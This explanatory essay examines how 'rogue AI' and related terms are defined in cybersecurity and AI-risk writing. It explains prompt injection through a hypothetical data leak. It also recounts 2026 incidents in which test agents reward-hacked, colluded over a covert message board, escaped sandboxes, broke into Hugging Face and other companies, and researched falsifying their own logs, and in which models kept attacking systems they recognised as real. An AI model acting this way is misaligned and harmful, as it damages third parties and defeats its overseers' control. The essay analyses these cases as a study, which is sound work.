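# "Rogue AI" in public cybersecurity messaging: why the term is used and how it affects which risks get priority

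## The difference between a system that acts uninstructed and a tool used by an attacker

"Rogue AI" is a loose public term for an AI system that acts against the interests or rules of the people responsible for it. Security companies, officials and reporters apply it to several kinds of event. Some include systems that an outsider has hijacked or that a criminal built for attacks, while others do not. The main alternative term is "misuse", which means that people use an AI system to do harm, as they might use any other tool. Accounts of the same event often use both terms. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of how these systems work and where their instructions come from.

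### Agents, test environments and planted instructions

Most of the disputed events involve AI agents. An ordinary chatbot produces text, and a person reads it and decides what to do next. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company database. Software around the model, called the harness, passes it a goal, such as "prepare the monthly absence report". The model generates a first step, perhaps a database query. The harness runs the query and returns the result, the model generates another step, and the loop continues until the job is done or something stops it. One request can set off dozens of actions that nobody checks beforehand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines agents in much this way and notes that an agent's mistake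 can do damage before anyone can intervene.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and limits. Some limits are technical. For example, an agent without a password for the payroll system cannot open it. Other limits are only written in the agent's instructions, such as "do not contact customers", and work only as long as the model follows them.

People call such agents autonomous because they act without step-by-step instruction. The term does not imply consciousness or intent. Bengio and colleagues list deception among the capabilities relevant to losing control of AI, but they define every capability on the list by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about whether the system has experiences. Likewise, "the agent searched for a password" describes a series of commands without implying a motive.

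Before developers release an agent, they test what it can do, including dangerous things like breaking into computers. They run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated system with dummy files and targets where the agent can act without reaching the outside world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists sandboxing among the requirements for further progress in agent safety. But people can make mistakes when they set up a sandbox. If someone leaves a network connection open, an agent told to break into a practice machine may break into a real one, as happened in several incidents in 2026.

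In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the fact that a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all as text. No fully reliable mechanism separates instructions from material the model is only supposed to read. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction where the agent will come across it, such as in white text on a white page, in an email or in the comments field of a database. The instruction might be to send the contents of a folder to a certain address. If the model follows it, the agent acts for the attacker with the operator's permissions, and the attacker never has to break into the operator's computers. Bengio and colleagues consider these attacks particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

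### Three questions for sorting an event

Any security event that involves an AI system can be sorted with three questions:

1. Who directed the harmful act: the operator, an outside attacker, or nobody?
2. Did the act lie within what the operator had authorised?
3. Which human decision or technical safeguard failed?

On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents. The practices concern what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order requires agencies to use for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA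 Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. According to the lawyers' summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies therefore class the results of prompt injection as instructed, along with those of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model. The summary also contrasts control incidents, where the AI system is the source, with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target.

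Other specialists classify incidents differently. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error, and intentional ones, such as backdoors and poisoned training data. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunction, but their chapter on malfunctions includes prompt injection, which they explain as a way of deliberately making a system fail. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan for one part of NIST's general guidance to cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That second part would group misuse with malfunction, although the definition of a control incident separates them. The same event can therefore fall into different categories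 under different schemes, even though who directed it has not changed.

Whether an agent is authorised to do something is separate from whether someone directed it to, and authorisation is narrower than technical access. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. Such an agent can pursue an approved goal in a way that nobody approved. An agent can also do exactly what its operator authorised and the act can still be wrong, as when a manager tells it to copy a rival's customer list. A criminal who runs his own agent is its operator, so the agent stays within its orders but lacks the victim's permission. Limits are also often unspoken. The US definition covers implicit as well as explicit policies, so an investigator must work out what the operator would have forbidden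 if anyone had thought of it.

Even when nobody directed an AI agent's actions, somebody gave it a password, connected the test machine to the internet or decided that large exports needed no approval. Security staff judge such choices about safeguards by the rule of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access that its task requires. They are also used to dealing with harm caused without malice. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) notes that threats from a company's own staff may come from malicious conduct, negligence or unintentional actions. The comparison with staff is useful but limited. Disciplining an agent, unlike disciplining a careless clerk, makes no sense, so the inquiry has to go on to the people who built the agent and set it up.

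### One database, three causes

A hypothetical haulage firm has 4,000 employees. Its personnel office runs an agent that can browse the web and open the personnel database, which holds home addresses and bank details. One night the agent copies all 4,000 records to a public file-sharing site, where strangers download them.

Suppose an outside attacker buys a personnel officer's password, signs in under her name and tells the firm's AI system to export the database. The account has the necessary permissions, but the firm never authorised him to ask for anything. The login failed as a safeguard, and a second check, such as a code sent to the officer's phone, would probably have kept him out. Most of the blame belongs to the attacker, and some to the firm if it had put off adding that check. The firm would respond by resetting the password, strengthening the login and calling the police.

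Suppose instead that the order came from a planted web page. The officer had asked the agent to compare pension providers, and on one of the pages it opened, a criminal had hidden text instructing any visiting agent to export personnel records. An attacker again directed the act, but he never had an account at the firm and may not even have known its name. The officer had authorised the agent to read web pages, but not to use the database. Resetting her password would not help. The attack worked because an agent reading untrusted pages could open the personnel database in the same session and export records in bulk without a person's approval. The firm has to separate those two kinds of access or require human approval between them. The criminal is still to blame, but people will also ask why the supplier sold the agent in this form and why the firm installed it that way.

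In the remaining version, no attacker is behind the export. The officer asked the agent to test a new payroll form and fix whatever made it fail. The firm's written instructions required made-up records for testing, but the form rejected those records, so the agent fetched the real ones. The form could load data only from a web address, so the agent put the file on a public site. Both steps helped complete an innocent task, but they broke the firm's rules. The police may look for whoever downloaded the file, but they have no suspect to find for the export. The firm has to replace its written rule with a technical barrier, and the developer has to find out why the model's output departed from the rule and perhaps retrain it. Blame is harder to place because the firm relied on a written rule to protect bank details and the developer sold a model that did not reliably follow that rule.

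This last version has experimental support. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) shows that agents can exceed their limits even when the task is legitimate and solvable, and concludes that control over long tasks depends on preserving the prohibitions as carefully as the goal.

In all three versions, strangers have the 4,000 employees' bank details, and the employees must watch their accounts for the same length of time. Limiting the agent to fetching only totals, or one record at a time, would have reduced the loss in every version. The other remedies depend on the cause, so a firm that misreads it may spend its money on the wrong one.

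Investigators can easily misread the cause, because the next morning the firm's logs might show much the same thing in all three versions: a valid account, a query that the system allowed and an upload. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. An AI system may also produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators cannot count on replaying an event to find its cause. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, takes the victims' side and calls the official definition's exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. He has a commercial interest, but he has a point about the first hours, when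 the firm must stop the agent, cancel its credentials and save the logs, whoever gave the order. The distinction starts to matter when the firm decides what to repair and whom to pursue.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. None of the three versions fits that definition, because the firm can switch its agent off. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use the phrase more broadly in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that it always depends on who holds it and at what level. By that definition, the firm lost control of its records but kept control of its network and its business.

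### What a frame does

A newspaper has to choose a headline before the forensic report is ready, and the headline will already suggest a cause. Communication scholars call this way of describing an event a frame, and the comparison below uses the account in Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. In framing an event, a writer defines a problem, identifies its cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. His example was American news coverage during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

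| Part of the frame | "Rogue AI" | "Misuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An AI system acts against the people responsible for it | A person does harm with a capable tool |
| Cause | The system's own behaviour, and the training that produced it | The attacker's aims, and access to the tool |
| Moral judgement | The machine is untrustworthy; its maker may have been reckless | The attacker is guilty |
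| Remedy | Contain the system, retrain it, shut it down or slow its development | Catch the attacker, close the account, restrict access, strengthen ordinary defences |

The table shows all four parts of each frame, but few real texts include them all, and Entman allowed for this. Drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, he also pointed out that a frame can have great power once a single term that conveys it is widely accepted, because people who use a different term may seem less credible or may not be understood. "Rogue AI" is short enough to have this effect in a headline.

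To show how much wording can matter, Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the cautious programme as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent chose the same programme when it was described as one under which 400 would die. The experiment concerned a single choice on paper, however, and Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, who bring beliefs of their own.

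Frames also influence readers by what they leave out. In the planted web page case, the agent acted against its operator, which fits the broad sense of "rogue AI", and a criminal used the agent to steal records, which fits "misuse". The headline "Rogue AI leaks 4,000 staff records" leaves out the criminal, while "Hackers use AI to steal 4,000 staff records" includes him, but a reader of either headline would not learn that the firm had let a web-browsing agent open its personnel database.

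## How the term entered cybersecurity and what its users mean by it

Security staff used "rogue" long before anyone applied it to AI agents. A rogue access point is a wireless device connected to a company's network without permission, and rogue security software is a fake antivirus program that tricks people into paying for it. A rogue employee abuses the access that comes with a job. In these terms "rogue" means "unauthorised" or "deceptive", and people who use them don't assume that the wireless device has aims of its own. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI have used the same word for a machine that could endanger humanity. "Rogue AI" in cybersecurity inherits both meanings, which imply different causes.

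### The term in writing on AI risk

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) formally defined the term on 22 May 2023 in his essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He wrote that a "potentially rogue AI" is an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". The definition depends on how much harm the system could do, regardless of who wanted the harm or whether the system has done anything yet. Bengio added that no AI systems this dangerous existed at the time.

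Bengio argued that people could build a potentially rogue AI. He reasoned that human brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person. Such a computer would outdo people because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet quickly. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. A system with all these abilities would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed the well-being of humanity. Bengio granted that harm might not follow and that researchers might learn to design safe goals. But he replied that they had not yet learned how, and that even a slight mismatch between human aims and the machine's goals could become dangerous if the machine was far more capable than people.

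Bengio described two ways in which a rogue AI could arise. In the simpler one, a "genocidal human" builds it on purpose. Bengio's definition does not require disobedience, so an AI that perfectly obeyed a mass murderer would count as rogue. In the other, nobody intends harm, but the system takes a harmful route to a goal that people gave it. An AI asked to fix climate change, for example, might design a virus that kills much of the human population. The leak of the haulage firm's bank details would not count as rogue AI under this definition, no matter who ordered the export.

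The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* repeated Bengio's definition, but three researchers at the same organisation drew the boundary differently that year. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause. It separates malicious use, where the cause is intentional, from rogue AIs, where the cause is internal to the AI. Its other two categories are competitive pressure and accidents in organisations. The rogue AI category includes systems that push a flawed measure of success to extremes, systems whose goals drift, systems that seek power because it helps with their other goals, and systems that appear to be under control when they are not.

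Hendrycks and colleagues let the two categories overlap. In their chapter on malicious use, they wrote that "malicious actors could intentionally create rogue AIs" and gave the example of ChaosGPT. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent instructed to "destroy humanity". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but could do little more. Although ChaosGPT was following its instructions, Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as an early example of a rogue AI because of its goal, and as malicious use because people had given it that goal.

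### Trend Micro's three types

The security company Trend Micro brought the two meanings together in a 2024 series of articles. The series opened with Bengio's comparison of AI to a bear that has become smart enough to escape its cage, so that people can only try to build a better cage. It then applied the comparison to company networks. Trend Micro defined rogue AI as systems that "act against the interests of their creators, users, or humanity in general". Unlike Bengio's, this definition doesn't require catastrophe, so a faulty office chatbot can qualify.

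Trend Micro distinguished three types of rogue AI. An accidental rogue results from human error or the limits of the technology. In one example, a company's internal help chatbot answers a question about career development by revealing individual salaries. A subverted rogue is an existing system that an attacker has repurposed, for instance by prompt injection. A malicious rogue is one that an attacker designs and runs, often on other people's computers. Trend Micro described a small language model, disguised as a system update, that reads the victim's emails and sends back only the valuable information.

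The malicious type fits the general definition badly. Trend Micro acknowledged that such a system does what its designer intended, so it does not act against its creator. It qualifies only if harm to the victims counts as acting against "humanity in general". Another of the company's examples involves no unusual behaviour by an AI system, and most people would call it misuse of a stolen account. A program that poses as a privacy tool searches the victim's computer for access to AI services. Its owners sell that access to criminals, who use it to produce fraudulent messages.

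The limits of the accidental type are also unclear. Trend Micro's opening article listed hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, among the faults of accidental rogues. A later article excluded common hallucinations because they are always possible with generative AI. It also gave HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, as fictional examples of accidental rogues, which puts them in the same category as the chatbot that disclosed salaries.

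In the same series, Trend Micro quoted Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, on OpenAI's o1-preview model. Apollo believed that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, in which a system covertly pursues an aim that its users did not give it. It did not believe that the model could scheme to catastrophic effect, but said that its tests could not definitively rule this out. Trend Micro was by then using the same evidence as researchers who worry about human extinction, while advising its customers to protect their data and tools.

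Trend Micro mainly complained that other security organisations did not link the cause of an AI failure with the context of an attack. The cause includes who or what produced the failure, when it arose and whether anyone intended it, while the context is who is attacking whom and with whose resources. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, had a list for language models that offered remedies but did not separate intentional from accidental causes. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that covered hijacking but not AI that an attacker installs. Trend Micro gave more credit to MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks that records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system was released.

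The complaint was sound because a defender needs all these facts, but Trend Micro's own vocabulary made them harder to separate. Bengio had used "misalignment" for a mismatch between what people truly intend and how the AI understands its task and behaves. Trend Micro used it both for systems that behave in unintended ways and for systems that an attacker has compromised. It also used "intentional" misalignment for cases where someone uses an AI service to attack. A security manager and an AI researcher could therefore disagree about what both "misaligned" and "rogue" mean.

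### One OWASP entry in several wordings

OWASP gave the term a more official standing in December 2025, when it included "Rogue Agents" as the last entry in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on AI agents. Resilient Cyber (2025), a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board, quoted OWASP's definition, which begins "Malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function or authorized scope". Both adjectives suggest an attacker, since "malicious" most naturally describes an agent built to do harm and "compromised" describes one that someone has taken over.

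OWASP's leaders presented the entry differently when they launched the list. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote that some agents had begun showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example was an incident at the software company Replit, where a coding agent misbehaved without any attacker. They placed hidden instructions from outsiders under a separate entry, "Agent Goal Hijack". In *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the trade publication TechRepublic gave a third version, summarising the entry as "compromised or misaligned agents", which replaces malicious agents with misaligned ones.

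OWASP's longer catalogue of threats to AI agents separates these causes, but not consistently. It lists rogue agents, again "malicious or compromised", as one threat, and misaligned and deceptive behaviour as another. In the summary table, misaligned behaviour arises "without direct malicious input", but the detailed description of the same threat a few pages later includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) found a related gap in OWASP's guide to systems of several agents. That guide discusses the deliberate manipulation of an agent's aims, but not the unintended drift that can occur as one agent passes a task to the next.

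Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a company that sells security software, offers a way to reconcile the wordings. Snyk distinguishes the event that sends an agent off course from the agent's behaviour afterwards. Prompt injection may be the starting point, but "rogue agent" refers to the later period, when the operator can no longer rely on the agent to keep to its stated goals and limits. In Snyk's fictional example, an agent called Indexer maintains a company's search index. It reads a planted document, disguised as an ordinary memo, that recommends broader coverage and more weight for popular pages. Indexer keeps applying this advice to later documents. Without exceeding its technical permissions, it begins to index files outside its approved sources and ranks security warnings so low that staff stop finding them.

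Snyk's approach helps a security team watching for strange behaviour, because the team can call Indexer rogue before knowing where the memo came from. It also makes the term almost independent of cause. Snyk's real-world comparison is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update left old code running on one server. No attacker was involved, and the trading system was conventional automated software. Entrepreneur's *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing* extends "rogue AI" further, to systems that merely produce unpredictable results, which could describe almost any serious fault.

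### What counts as a control incident

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA avoided the word "rogue" when they defined a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Their definition depends on the cause, since it covers only uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. Such an incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not harm outsiders. An agent that disables its monitoring software inside a laboratory could therefore qualify.

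The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Suppose engineers start a test and then notice that the agent could have reached the public internet. If the agent never used the connection, it took no uninstructed action, but the test may still have been a near-miss. Companies can learn about weak safeguards from such cases without first showing that an AI system misbehaved.

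The agencies say in a footnote that actions resulting from prompt injection or a backdoor, which they count as instructed, are not "the primary cause" of a control incident. The word "primary" seems to allow for events that are only partly instructed. For example, if hidden text tells an agent to export a file and the agent also deletes its activity log, which the text never mentioned, investigators may have to decide whether the deletion is itself a control incident.

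How Indexer's actions are classified can depend on who wrote the memo and why, which nobody can observe in the agent's behaviour. If an attacker planted the memo to distort the search results, the agencies would probably treat the resulting actions as instructed. If a colleague wrote it in good faith for human readers and the agent misapplied it, the same actions could be a control incident, because no adversary was involved. Snyk would call the agent rogue in both cases.

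An event can fall into the category even if human error contributed to it. The agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness or misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. "Uninstructed" therefore means that no one directed the agent to take the action, even if someone's mistake made it possible.

US law and NIST's guidance define a cybersecurity incident by what happens to information, to a computer system or to the rules that protect them. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and can affect any target. An agent that breaks into another company's network without instruction causes both kinds of incident. An agent that makes a payment, contacts outsiders or moves industrial machinery without authorisation may cause a control incident that is not a cybersecurity incident.

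The haulage firm's leak is a cybersecurity incident in all three versions, because strangers obtained confidential records. It could also be a control incident only in the version without an attacker. A company that reported only control incidents would leave out the leak that began with a planted web page, even though the company's own agent had exported the files.

### Which definitions include which cases

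Another case is AI that employees use without their employer's approval, which security staff usually call "shadow AI". An employee might paste a contract into a personal chatbot account, and the chatbot might do exactly what she asks. This is the closest parallel to a rogue access point, since the only thing wrong with the tool is that nobody approved it. According to Trend Micro, OWASP's guidance describes shadow AI as the most pressing non-adversarial threat for many organisations. Trend Micro wrote that "rogues thrive in shadow", which treats unapproved use as a condition that helps rogue AI develop and hide, rather than as a type of rogue AI.

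The table below compares the main definitions. Where a definition does not mention a case, the entry applies its wording to that case.

| Source and term | Nobody instructed it | An attacker hijacked it | Someone built it to attack | Staff use it without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio: potentially rogue AI | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophe | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophe | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophe | No |
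| Hendrycks and colleagues: rogue AIs | Yes | No, this is malicious use | Called rogue, but placed under malicious use | No |
| Trend Micro: rogue AI | Yes, "accidental" | Yes, "subverted" | Yes, "malicious" | No, but it helps rogue AI to spread |
| OWASP's definition, as quoted by Resilient Cyber: rogue agents | Not mentioned | Yes, "compromised" | Yes, "malicious" | No |
| OWASP's launch post, by Sotiropoulos and colleagues: rogue agents | Yes | Placed under a separate entry | Not mentioned | No |
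| NIST, NSA and CISA: SI control incident | Yes, if the action is significant and breaks the operator's limits | No | No | No |

Read literally, OWASP's formal definition covers agents that an attacker built or took over, but the US agencies' definition of a control incident excludes them. TechRadar's headline nevertheless presented the US document as a script for "rogue AI agents". A reader who knew the term from OWASP's definition would expect the document to give advice about hijacked agents.

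Two people can therefore agree that rogue AI is a growing threat when one may mean criminals who plant instructions on web pages and the other models that break rules with no attacker present. They could also count the same incidents differently. If a company has suffered nine prompt injections and one uninstructed action, it has had ten cases of rogue AI under Trend Micro's definition but at most one control incident under the US definition. A count of "rogue AI" incidents is therefore hard to interpret unless its source specifies which causes it includes.

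### How definitions of "loss of control" differ

The policy term "loss of control" is no more settled than "rogue AI", but its users mostly disagree on different points. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions from governments and researchers. Some authors reserve the term for AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some write about losing oversight rather than control, and they also disagree about whether people must be unable to recover control.

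Whether loss of control has already happened can depend on which side of this last disagreement one takes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to an incident in which a coding system erased a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They concluded that the incident fits the European definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not the report's, because people regained control easily.

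Few of these definitions depend on who directed the system. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for instance, covers an AI system that behaves contrary to the instructions of its designers or operators. A hijacked agent could qualify under that wording, although its actions would not count as a control incident. Stix and colleagues attribute loss of control to malfunctions, which they divide into misalignment and other failures.

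One proposal clarifies the term "loss of control" by dividing it into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, though possible, to stop. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The upper limit of deviation is set at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold taken from a 2011 US assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Most of the agent failures that companies deal with would fall far below this limit.

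Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so all 12 scenarios were more severe than a deviation. They wanted to measure severity and persistence separately but used the same cost estimate for both, a weakness they partly acknowledge. As a result, readers of their graph cannot tell a brief, very damaging disaster from one that does the same total damage over many years.

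Chin and colleagues object that even Stix and colleagues never define control. They define it in terms of people's ability to set and achieve goals, so disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI system gaining it. If a faulty agent scrambles a hospital's appointments, the managers lose some control over treating patients, even though the agent hasn't taken charge of anything and they can switch it off.

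## The incidents of 2025 and 2026 and what each one shows

Most of the incidents behind the argument over "rogue AI" happened during a few months of 2026, in tests where people had told AI models to break into computers. It is harder to say who directed the harm in these incidents than in the haulage firm's case, because the testers ordered an attack on a practice target and the models went on to attack real companies.

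In most of these tests the model had to "capture the flag", which means finding secret text that the testers have hidden on a practice machine. Developers usually switch off the filters that stop the public version from helping with attacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The isolation of the test environment is then almost the only safeguard against harm.

Nearly all the published accounts of the incidents come from organisations whose models or tests caused them. Those organisations know the most about what happened, but they also have reasons to describe it favourably, so outside checks and later corrections are important.

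### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of the systems that run its service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

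OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software to obtain a flag. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the one weakness specified for each task. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but it let them use an internal store of software packages to install what they needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another in this store and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

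The best outside evidence comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

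The trouble started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents had enough computing time to keep trying for days. They soon worked out how to produce a correct flag without exploiting the program. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating.

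Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account gives more weight to attempts to look up solutions. In both accounts, the agents were reward hacking, which means getting a result that is rewarded in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's own version of it did not check how a result was obtained, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score.

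Before each action, the agents generated reasoning text that investigators could read afterwards. It included statements that the attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and outside the task. Even so, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to help other agents and to the expected value of the shared research on cheating. Some agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, and they found no reasoning about fooling people.

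Many of the agents were following instructions from other agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of the board's total while it was active. OpenAI describes another agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, until a message on the board told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. No person at OpenAI and no outside adversary had started this chain of orders, so the attack as a whole was uninstructed in the sense the US agencies later adopted.

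People had several chances to stop it. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task could not open the linked files and tried to get round the internet controls. By 26 May agents had got online, and some had used other people's exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around the same time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet.

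On 27 June a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, removed the agents' credentials and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board running the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mainly about these missed warnings.

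Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

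This case comes closest to what most people would mean by "rogue AI". Nobody directed the attack, the agents' instructions ruled it out, and the agents had to get past technical barriers to carry it out. But OpenAI also ran tens of thousands of agents through a shared service with internet access, gave many of them impossible tasks, and failed to act on its own alarms.

The outside investigation had limits. The investigators took no payment, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they marked. But they had only six days at OpenAI, the company defined the period under review, and they could not run the research model themselves. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse around 1,300 very long records. They caught it making errors and warned that it may have described the agents' conduct too charitably.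 The message figures come from a copy of the board itself and are more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did.

### Models that testers had told were offline

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July, after checking 141,006 runs, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environments. In every case the instructions stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

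Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning text but continued.

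Another model, Claude Mythos 5, put malicious software in a public library from which programmers install code. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining case, an internal research model that could not reach its practice target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

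Anthropic argued in July that these were closer to failures of the test set-up than failures of the models. Practice networks are realistic on purpose, so a model told it is offline has some reason to treat a realistic company as part of the exercise. The argument was weakest for Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real and carried on.

Anthropic withdrew much of this defence after later experiments. The researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the run, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to judge that the systems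 were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, which it called biased reasoning. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

The same method gave different results for the other two models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a plain list of permitted targets might well have protected the company it attacked. The research model had seemed the best behaved of the three because it stopped by itself, but it continued in most of the reruns, and Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

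The new assessment also reported more serious harm than the July account, which had described only access and extraction. It states that Opus 4.7 had deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk. It also added a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed this break-in, and a second search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as severe.

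The July account identified an open connection as the failure. The corrected account adds that the models discounted strong evidence. Anthropic still believes that none of the break-ins would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. It also found no sign in any of the runs that a model was pursuing a goal other than the one it had been given.

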